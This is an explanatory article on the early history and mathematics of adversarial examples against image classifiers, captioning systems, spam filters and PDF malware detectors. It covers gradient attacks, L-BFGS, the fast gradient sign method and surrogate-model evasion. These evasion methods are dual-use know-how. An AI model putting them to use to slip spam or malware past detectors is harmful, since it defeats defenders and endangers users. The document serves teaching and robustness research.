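# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and captioning systems: the early demonstrations and their lessons

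## What does it mean to steer a vision model with a small change?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, while people still see the original content. In images, the alteration, called a perturbation, is usually a faint pattern of changes to the pixel values. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after a perturbation too weak to see is added. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, and by 2019 other researchers had extended it from single labels to whole sentences.

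The attacks targeted image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, and captioning systems, which describe it in a sentence. Both compute their answer from the pixels through a long series of arithmetic steps. Anyone who can trace those steps backwards can work out which pixel values to raise or lower to change the answer.

### From pixels to probabilities

A greyscale image of height h and width w is a list of h × w numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image has three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The values usually run from 0 to 255 in whole steps, or levels, and many papers divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

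Larger pictures give an attacker many more numbers to adjust. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each with 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and most work on attacks uses the subset from its recognition challenge, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, a network that many of the early attacks targeted, takes in ImageNet pictures at 299 by 299 pixels, so each input has 268,203 numbers.

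A classifier is a function from such a list to one score per class. It consists of layers, each a fairly simple function of the previous layer's output, and the layers contain adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole thing as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where x is the image and Z(x) is the list of raw scores, the logits. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

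pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the class with the largest probability is the classifier's answer. Suppose a picture gets logits of 4 for "pig", 1 for "airliner" and 0 for "dog". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the airliner logit rises to 5 and the others stay the same, the probability of "airliner" rises to 0.73 and that of "pig" drops to 0.27. "Pig" loses probability only because the airliner logit rose, since its own logit is still 4.

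Training sets a model's weights by gradient descent. For each training image, a loss function measures how wrong the model is, typically as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of images. After training, the weights stay fixed and the model goes into use.

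### Changing the image instead of the weights

Backpropagation does not have to stop at the weights. It can carry on to the pixels and compute how the loss would change if each pixel value went up slightly, with all the weights held still. The resulting list is the input gradient. Mądry and colleagues set the two problems side by side, with θ for the weights, y for the correct label and δ for the perturbation:

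- Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y).
- Attack: keep θ fixed and choose δ, from a permitted set Δ, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

The set Δ limits the attacker to small changes. Without it, the attacker could paste in a photograph of an airliner, and "airliner" would then be a correct answer.

The input gradient has peaceful uses too. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to find out which parts of a picture mattered to an ImageNet classifier. A class score is a complicated function of the image, but close to any given image x a linear approximation serves well enough:

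score(x + δ) ≈ score(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Each g is the derivative of the score with respect to one pixel value, and a single backward pass computes all of them. Where g is large, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues treated such pixels as a clue to where the object was. An attacker can use the same derivatives to choose which pixels to change for the greatest effect.

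Suppose an image has only four pixel values, and the gradient of the airliner logit is (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.05) per level. The perturbation (3, −4, 0, 12) raises the first and fourth values, lowers the second, and leaves the third unchanged because its gradient is zero. The logit rises by about 0.3 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.7.

The approximation gets worse with distance from the starting image, so many attacks take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe a very simple version. The attack starts with the original image, computes the gradient of the desired class's score with respect to the pixels, and adds a small multiple of that gradient to the image. It repeats the last two steps until the desired class has the highest score. The step size should be small enough that the differences are barely visible.

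The slides advise using the logit for this rather than the softmax probability, and leave the reason as a question for the student. One reason is that a probability p changes with its own logit at the rate p(1 − p). If the desired class starts with a probability of one in ten thousand, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about ten thousand, and the first steps make almost no progress. Simonyan and colleagues also preferred raw scores, but for a different reason. They wanted pictures of one class only, and a probability can rise simply because the scores of rival classes fall.

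### Systems that write a sentence

A captioning system cannot pick from a fixed list of answers, because the number of possible sentences is practically endless. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) adapted a method from machine translation, where one network encoded a sentence as a list of numbers and another decoded that list into a second language. It replaced the first network with a convolutional network, the usual type for images, which applies the same small filters across the whole image to pick up local patterns. This network had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the output of its last hidden layer went to the decoder.

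The decoder was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Vinyals and colleagues used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, in which learned gates control what the memory keeps and drops. The network received the image once, before the first word. Feeding the image in again at every step gave worse results, because the network then overfitted to noise in the training images.

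At each step the decoder produces a logit for every word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities. Writing a caption is therefore a run of classifications, each of which depends on the image and on the words so far. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole sentence S for an image I:

p(S | I) = p(S₁ | I) × p(S₂ | I, S₁) × … × p(Sₙ | I, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The last item, Sₙ, is a marker that ends the sentence. If "a" has probability 0.5, "dog" after "a" has 0.4, "runs" after "a dog" has 0.3 and the end marker then has 0.9, the caption "a dog runs" has probability 0.054. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and training maximises the sum of those logarithms over captions that people wrote. Choosing the most likely word at each step doesn't always produce the most likely sentence, so Vinyals and colleagues used beam search,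 which kept the 20 best partial sentences at every step.

The encoder and decoder together form one differentiable function. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient of log p(S | I), the log-probability of sentence S given image I, with respect to the image, just as for a class score. This gradient accounts for all the words of the sentence at once.

Captioning systems learn from pictures that people have described. The most important dataset here is MSCOCO. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) explain in *Microsoft COCO Captions* that they paid crowd workers to write its captions. The workers had to describe all the important parts of a scene in at least eight words, and nearly every photograph got five captions, for a total of 413,915 captions across the 82,783 training images. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) report in a follow-up paper, also called *Show and Tell*, that an improved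 version of their model shared first place in a 2015 competition on this dataset. They also released the code so that other researchers could build the model and compute its gradients.

A sentence can be partly right, so it needs a graded score, unlike a label, which is either right or wrong. Papineni (2002) presented BLEU as a measure of how close a machine translation is to professional human translations. BLEU computes the fractions of a sentence's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in a reference sentence, combines the four fractions in a geometric mean, and lowers the score if the sentence is too short. For the sentence "a dog runs on the beach" and the reference "a dog runs on the grass", the fractions are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, and the fourth root of that gives a score of 0.76. METEOR, another translation score, matches words between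 the two sentences, including synonyms and different forms of the same word. The score rises with the share of each sentence's words that are matched and falls when the matches are scattered.

These scores measure wording and can mislead. On MSCOCO, the 2014 model of Vinyals and colleagues scored 27.7 on BLEU (on a scale to 100), while human captions scored 21.7 when compared with one another. On METEOR, people scored slightly higher than the model, 25.2 to 23.7. Human judges favored the human captions by a much wider margin, rating them 3.89 on average and the model's 2.37, on a scale from 1 to 4 and for a different set of photographs. Chen and colleagues add that BLEU works poorly on individual sentences because long runs of matching words are rare in any single pair. A high score between the attacker's target sentence and the system's caption is therefore decent evidence that the attack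 succeeded, but reading the two sentences is a better check.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

A targeted attack must produce an answer the attacker chose in advance, which for a captioning system may be a complete sentence. An untargeted attack needs only a wrong answer, so it is easier, but it can succeed in ways that hardly matter. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. Confusing these two breeds is a minor error compared with labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

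Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and so can compute its gradients and do the other calculations described earlier. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. Usage varies. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, note that some researchers still call an attack black-box when the attacker knows the architecture or the training procedure but not the parameters, while others call it "semi-black-box". Few real attackers have white-box access to someone else's system, but researchers test with it to see how a model performs in the worst case.

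### Measuring a small change

The size of a perturbation is usually given as a norm, a formula that reduces the whole list of changes to one number. The literature on attacks relies on three of them. For the perturbation (3, −4, 0, 12) used above, they come out as follows:

| Norm | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values change | 3 |
| L2 | the root of the summed squares | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13 |
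| L-infinity | the largest single change, ignoring its sign | 12 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, L2 becomes 13/255, or about 0.051, and L-infinity becomes 0.047, while L0 is still 3. Two details make papers confusing to compare. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels in L0, so changing a pixel's red value alone counts as one, and so does changing all three colours. They also describe L2 in passing as a "root-mean-square" distance, although their formula takes no mean. The root-mean-square of the same four changes would be 6.5, and for a full-sized image the two figures differ by a factor of several hundred.

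The norms can rank the same two changes differently. The perturbation (6, −6, 6, −6) has an L0 of 4, an L2 of 12 and an L-infinity of 6. It is larger than (3, −4, 0, 12) by L0, slightly smaller by L2, and half the size by L-infinity. A limit on L0 lets an attacker change a few pixels drastically, while a limit on L-infinity lets them change every pixel, but none by much.

The literature often calls these changes "imperceptible", although the norms used to measure them are calculated without testing what people can see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) says that researchers usually assume, implicitly, that the norm is a proxy for perception. The case for L-infinity, for instance, began from the idea that digital devices cannot register differences below a certain size. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls that choice "reasonable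 but arbitrary", since people also react to how many pixels have changed. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that a viewer would hardly notice a slight rotation of a picture, yet the rotation changes so many pixel values that its norm is large.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledged in 2016 that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and used the three norms because earlier work had. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms fit human perception, and the rest gave no justification. When Sen and colleagues tested 42 people, no pixel norm matched what they noticed. Later tests had mixed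 results. In *SCOOTER* (2025), which studied attacks without a norm limit, viewers easily spotted the supposedly invisible changes. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who were looking for perturbations of up to 16 levels picked out only 42 per cent of the altered images.

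## How was the weakness discovered?

Researchers first studied such attacks on spam filters, about ten years before anyone reported them for photographs. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to attack neural networks. One group came from computer security, and the other wanted to know what image classifiers had learned.

### Spam filters

By 2004 many email filters learned from examples which words were typical of spam. The usual method, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. Spammers soon began padding their messages with words typical of legitimate mail.

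*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game in which each change to a message costs the spammer something and each message that gets through earns a fixed amount. The spammer's best move is the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Suppose a message is 3 points over the threshold, and the most innocent words have weights of −1.3, −1.1 and −0.8. Adding those three words lowers the total by 3.2, so the message passes with its sales pitch unchanged.

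Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms. A second filter, which accounted for the spammer's best move, missed only 93 of the padded messages and blocked no legitimate mail, but it had exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and method. When the spammer and filter took turns adapting, they never reached a stable state, and words that worked in one round failed in the next and then worked again.

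Dalvi's spammer knew the filter's weights, but *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied a black-box attacker, who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker takes one legitimate message and one spam message, and turns one into the other word by word until the filter's classification changes. The messages just before and after the change differ by a single word and lie on opposite sides of the filter's decision boundary, which makes them a good starting point for testing other words.

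Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In 16 to 28 per cent of attempts, the algorithm found no such pair. In the rest, it disguised a spam message by changing a median of 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the list of words it could use. More than half of these disguises changed at most 17 per cent more words than the minimum possible. The algorithm needed many test messages, with medians from 9,000 to 261,000.

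A companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that adding 30 well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who couldn't send test messages to the filter needed up to 150 words. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them.

### A gradient attack on malware detectors

These spam filters were linear, meaning that they added up weights. Many researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be harder to fool. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a detector for malicious PDF files that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published in 2013. It used a non-linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between two classes and places it as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The most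 aggressive attack that Šrndić and Laskov could devise succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of malicious files. They suspected that the non-linearity protected the detector.

Biggio and Roli thought that the attack was too weak, since it suited linear classifiers. They tested this with Šrndić, Laskov and others. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, considered classifiers that compute a single score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Their attack solves this problem:

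minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the original file, d measures how much the attacker has changed it, and d_max is the largest change allowed. The attacker could stop as soon as the score turns negative, but the defender could then catch the file by shifting the threshold slightly. It is safer for the attacker to push the score as low as possible within that limit.

The algorithm follows the input gradient downhill in small steps until the score stops improving. If a step goes outside the permitted region, the algorithm moves back to the region's edge.

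A classifier's score is a poor guide in places where it had no training examples. The descent can wander into such a place and get stuck while the score is still positive. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the attack towards typical legitimate examples:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to an example and shrinks with distance at a rate set by h. The number λ sets the strength of the pull, which is absent when λ = 0. They called this the mimicry component. Its drawback is that the attack takes a less direct path and often needs more changes to reach the same score.

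They demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then let the algorithm alter a 3 by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, equivalent to turning about 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the classifier soon labelled the image a 7, although it looked only faintly like one. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) repeated the demonstration in *AdversariaLib* and saw no resemblance to a 7. With mimicry (λ = 10), the image became a mixture of a 3 and a 7. Fooling this classifier did not require making the image look like a 7.

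The PDF detectors were a more realistic target. They counted keywords that describe the objects in a file, using about 100 different keywords on average. Removing an object can corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues let the attacker only add objects. With each detector set to wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of legitimate files, adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear SVM. An attacker could raise one of the counts just by inserting comments. Non-linear SVMs were somewhat harder to evade, but the attack worked against them too.

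Neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much more robust because the attack was flawed. Far from the boundary, the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped after a few steps. The mimicry component gave the descent a direction in these flat regions and made the attack far more effective.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the type of classifier but not its parameters. This attacker collected 100 files, labeled them with the target classifier's outputs, and trained a surrogate model on them. When the attack did not use mimicry, files altered to fool the surrogate evaded the target almost as often as files altered with full knowledge of the target.

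### The search for the smallest change

In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were not studying security. In the first half of the paper, they tested whether single units inside a network stand for recognisable features, and found that random combinations of units look just as meaningful. The second half is about stability. According to Biggio and Roli, the group searched for the smallest changes that would alter a network's output and expected the background or the object itself to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible.

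For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a label l of the attacker's choosing, they wanted the perturbation r that solves this problem:

- minimise ‖r‖₂, the L2 norm of r
- subject to f(x + r) = l, so that the classifier f outputs the chosen label
- and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ, so that all m pixel values stay in range.

The condition on the label makes the problem hard to solve directly. A label switches abruptly from one class to another, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

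minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is low when the network gives the chosen label a high probability, and c sets the penalty for changing the image. When c is very high, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and when c is close to zero, the size of the change hardly matters. They solved the problem separately for different values of c. Their paper describes looking for the smallest c that produces the chosen label, but because c multiplies the size of the change, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces that label.

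They solved each problem with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that stores recent gradients and uses them to estimate how the slope is changing. It usually reaches a minimum in fewer steps than plain gradient descent. The box-constrained version keeps every pixel value within its permitted range. The penalty method would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a neural network's loss has many valleys, so the result is an approximation and a smaller perturbation may exist.

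The approximation was good enough to fool AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. Szegedy and colleagues published a set of altered photographs, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". They picked the photographs at random and had to magnify the perturbations tenfold to show them in print. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. In their MNIST experiments, they defined distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. If the same definition applies here, the typical change was 0.006508 × 255, or about 1.7 levels out of 255.

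They found such examples for every image they tried, on every network. One network had about a billion parameters and had been trained without labels on ten million images from YouTube. They had added a simple car detector to it, which no longer recognised cars once the images were altered.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured how much distortion it took to reduce a classifier's accuracy on its MNIST training images to zero. The linear classifiers differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

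| Classifier | Test error | Distortion (scale 0 to 1) | In levels of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 16 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 26 |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 36 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 15 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 17 |
| Autoencoder with a classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 22 |

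Heavy weight decay more than doubled the distortion the attack needed, but the classifier then misclassified one in five test digits. The linear classifiers have no hidden layers, so depth cannot be the only cause of the weakness.

Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise about 16 times the size of the adversarial changes, with a standard deviation of 1, to MNIST digits. The digits became hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 per cent. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial changes of 0.058 caused an error on every image, while noise of 0.1 caused none and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent.

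### Stability, pockets and bounds

Until then, researchers had generally assumed that a good classifier is stable close to its training images. If x is a training image and r is a small enough change to its pixels, the classifier should still give x + r a high probability of belonging to the correct class. Deep networks had drawn praise for recognising objects from new viewpoints, which seemed harder, since the pixel values differ greatly from those of any training image. The argument that networks had this wider ability depended on the assumption that they were stable at close range.

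The ostrich images showed that a network with low error on new photographs can still fail when an image is changed slightly. But the noise experiments showed that the networks were stable against nearly all small changes, and failed against particular ones that an optimiser could find.

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as "pockets" in the space of images. They guessed that the pockets are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that there is one near virtually every image. They compared them to the rational numbers. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The guess would explain how a network can do well on its test set and still be easy to fool.

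The comparison cannot be exact, because a network's scores change continuously with the pixels. An image that the network classifies correctly by a clear margin is therefore surrounded by a small region in which every image gets the same label. The guess also does not explain why the pockets exist, or why many adversarial examples also fooled separately trained networks. Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur, and an explanation based on the linear behaviour of networks soon replaced their guess.

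If the pockets are rare, the random distortions that many programs apply to training images will seldom hit one. The group therefore tried an early form of adversarial training, mixing a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. An MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for weight decay alone. The error fell only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. They reported the error on ordinary digits, but not whether the new network resisted fresh attacks.

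They also asked how much each layer can magnify a change. For layer k, they looked for a number Lₖ such that

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

for every input x and every change r, where φₖ(x) is the layer's output. A layer of this type multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and sets negative results to zero. Setting negatives to zero never increases the distance between two outputs, so the matrix's largest stretching factor can serve as Lₖ. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a bound for the whole network.

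For AlexNet's eight layers with weights, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. The first bound is above 1, so even the first layer may magnify a change. The product of the bounds is about 790,000, excluding the layers that rescale the signal.

A small bound guarantees that small perturbations can't change the label. Suppose the product were 2 and the logit for "pig" led all the others by 4. A perturbation r can shrink the gap between two logits by at most √2 × 2 × ‖r‖, so no perturbation with an L2 norm below 1.41 could change the label. With a product of 790,000, the same calculation guarantees the label only for perturbations with a norm below about 0.000004, far smaller than a one-level change in a single pixel.

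A large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. For example, one layer might double horizontal distances and halve vertical ones, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a bound of 2, so the product is 4, yet together they leave every distance unchanged. The product overstates the stretching when the direction one layer stretches most is not the one the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues gave the same caveat, and suggested penalising large bounds during training.

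### Who was first?

In November 2014, a speaker at Carnegie Mellon University presented the paper by Szegedy's group as the first on adversarial examples, in slides published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. Goodfellow (2018), who co-wrote the Szegedy paper, claims more narrowly that it was the first to draw the deep learning community's attention to the mistakes such examples cause.

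Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin in 2014, when the work on deep networks became widely known. They point to the spam research of 2004 and 2005, and to their own group's gradient attack and surrogate models. Because some of this work is their own, they have an interest in the dispute, and they overstate one claim. They write that their 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against non-linear classifiers, but the classifier that confused a 3 with a 7 was linear, and the non-linear ones in that paper were PDF detectors.

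Biggio and Roli describe two parallel discoveries in 2013, one by Biggio's group and the other by Szegedy and colleagues. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also describes the discoveries as independent. It traces such attacks back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial examples". Dalvi and colleagues had earlier used a similar formulation in their work on spam, where they searched for the easiest change that would alter a classifier's output. The new finding was that in deep networks for photographs this change could be almost invisible.

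Biggio and Roli also warn against considering only the smallest change that fools a classifier. That change shows how sensitive the classifier is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. To test security, they recommend limiting how much the attacker can change the input, letting the attack use the full amount, and recording how accuracy falls as the limit is raised.

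## Why do many tiny changes add up to a different answer?

Szegedy's group guessed that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, but didn't explain why a network would have such pockets. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums, not because they are extremely complex, as others had suggested. When a weighted sum has very many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the total.

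### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

A linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. For weights w, an image x and a perturbation δ, the score is

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

The attacker controls only the last term. Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε, which is a limit on the L-infinity norm. The best choice for each pixel is then to add ε if its weight is positive and subtract ε if its weight is negative. Every pixel now pushes the score the same way, by ε times the size of its weight. With n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the score rises by

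ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have an average magnitude of m = 0.01 and each value changes by ε = 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is slightly less than two levels out of 255. Changing one value moves the score by 0.00007 on average, but changing all of them can move it by about 10.5. If the score is a logit, a class that was one ten-thousandth as likely as the leading class becomes more than three times as likely as the original leader.

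Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing. If all the weights have magnitude m and a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down, most contributions cancel, and the total is typically ε × m × √n, or about 0.03. Consistent with this, Szegedy's group found that networks withstood noise much stronger than the perturbations that fooled them.

The attacker does not have to get every sign right. If three quarters of the changes raise the score and one quarter lower it, the score still rises by about 5.3.

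The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example small enough to check by hand, with ten inputs, most of them between 1 and 5 in size, and ten weights of 1 or −1. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight raises the score from −3 to 2, and the probability of the class from 5 to 88 per cent. An image has thousands of times as many inputs, so each change can be far smaller.

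Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why this is a fault. Digital images discard differences smaller than one level, so such differences shouldn't affect a classifier's output. But they still change a weighted sum if enough of them push it in the same direction.

### One step along the gradient

A deep network consists largely of weighted sums. Engineers favour units that set negative results to zero and leave the rest unchanged, because gradient descent works well on nearly linear functions. They also tune networks so that units with an S-shaped response usually operate in the nearly straight middle of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for a linear model to work on deep networks too.

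The linear approximation for class scores also works for the loss J of the correct label, with g as the input gradient:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ

This is the same problem as before, with g in place of w, so it has the same solution:

δ = ε × sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method takes the sign of each number in the gradient and multiplies it by ε. The sign function turns positive numbers into 1 and negative numbers into −1, and leaves zero unchanged. For the gradient (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.05) and an ε of 4 levels, the perturbation is (4, −4, 0, 4), and the linear estimate of the gain is 0.4 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4. The last pixel value matters far less than the second but changes just as much, because the same limit applies to both.

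L-BFGS computes many gradients for each image, while the fast gradient sign method needs only one backward pass, which made it fast enough for adversarial training. The original version is untargeted because it only raises the loss of the correct label.

The best-known picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows the method applied to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. It labels the sign pattern, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" with 8.2 per cent confidence. Adding 0.007 times that pattern to the photograph leaves it looking like the same panda, but the network now labels it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

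Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that he and his colleagues made the panda example by changing the 32-bit values that the network takes as input, and that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. An ordinary PNG file cannot store this change, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out, so saving the image in that format would undo the attack.

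Goodfellow and colleagues attacked whole test sets to get systematic results. Maxout networks did well on these datasets at the time. Each unit in a maxout network computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest.

| Classifier | Test images | ε | Errors under attack | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
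| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without the attack, logistic regression confused 3s and 7s in only 1.6 per cent of cases. Because this classifier's score is a weighted sum, the method is exact, and no other perturbation within the limit does more damage.

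The changes to the digits were clearly visible. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 gray levels. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or background, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The digit results therefore show that classifiers fail on images that people can still read. The evidence that the changes can be too small to see comes from photographs such as the panda.

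They also tested two other explanations. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks. Averaging several networks should then remove them, but an average of twelve maxout networks still failed on 91.1 per cent of attacked digits. The second was that models are vulnerable because they learn only to tell digits apart, without learning what digits look like. One model that learned both still failed on 97.5 per cent.

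### Broad regions instead of pockets

Goodfellow and colleagues added the sign pattern to an image of a handwritten 4 at many strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive ε, and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network classified the image as a 4 only in a narrow band around the original, and beyond that band the wrong labels held over long stretches. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, the label should have flickered between right and wrong as the perturbation grew.

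On this view, the direction of a change matters more than the exact point where it ends. An attacker needs a perturbation that is large enough and aligns well enough with the gradient, and many perturbations meet both conditions. This would also help explain why images made to fool one network often fool another.

The plot is limited evidence because it follows only one line through a space of 784 dimensions. Also, towards the ends of that line the picture is no longer a readable 4, so the answer "4" would not be correct there either. The argument that the regions are also wide in other directions depends on the arithmetic of matching signs.

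Radial basis function (RBF) networks behaved differently because they compare the image with stored reference points. In a simple version, the probability of a class is exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), where x is the image, μ is the reference point and β sets how fast the probability falls with distance. This probability is close to 1 near μ and close to 0 far from it, so moving the image further and further in one direction cannot keep making the network more certain.

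With ε at 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4 per cent of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2 per cent. Its average confidence on unaltered digits was 60.6 per cent. Confidence can fall below 10 per cent because the network gives each of the ten classes its own probability, and these need not add up to 1. A program could use low confidence to reject suspicious images.

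However, RBF units are poor at recognition because each responds to one specific pattern and doesn't respond well when the same object looks different. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks with similar units, but every version that resisted the attack made many errors on its own training images. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

### Confident labels for meaningless images

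If a network's confidence keeps growing along certain directions, the network should also give confident labels to images that look like nothing at all. In the same month, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that this happens. These "fooling images", as the paper calls them, are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they have no original content for people to recognise.

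Nguyen and colleagues produced most of these images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. For each class, the program stored the image that had received the highest probability so far. It then picked a stored image at random, altered it slightly and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher for any class than the stored one, the program replaced that class's stored image with it.

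Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel value was a separate number, and the search began with random noise. In the indirect version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sines and bell curves, so the images tended to have symmetry and repeated shapes. People had already used this method on a website to breed pictures of recognisable objects, and the researchers hoped their program would do the same.

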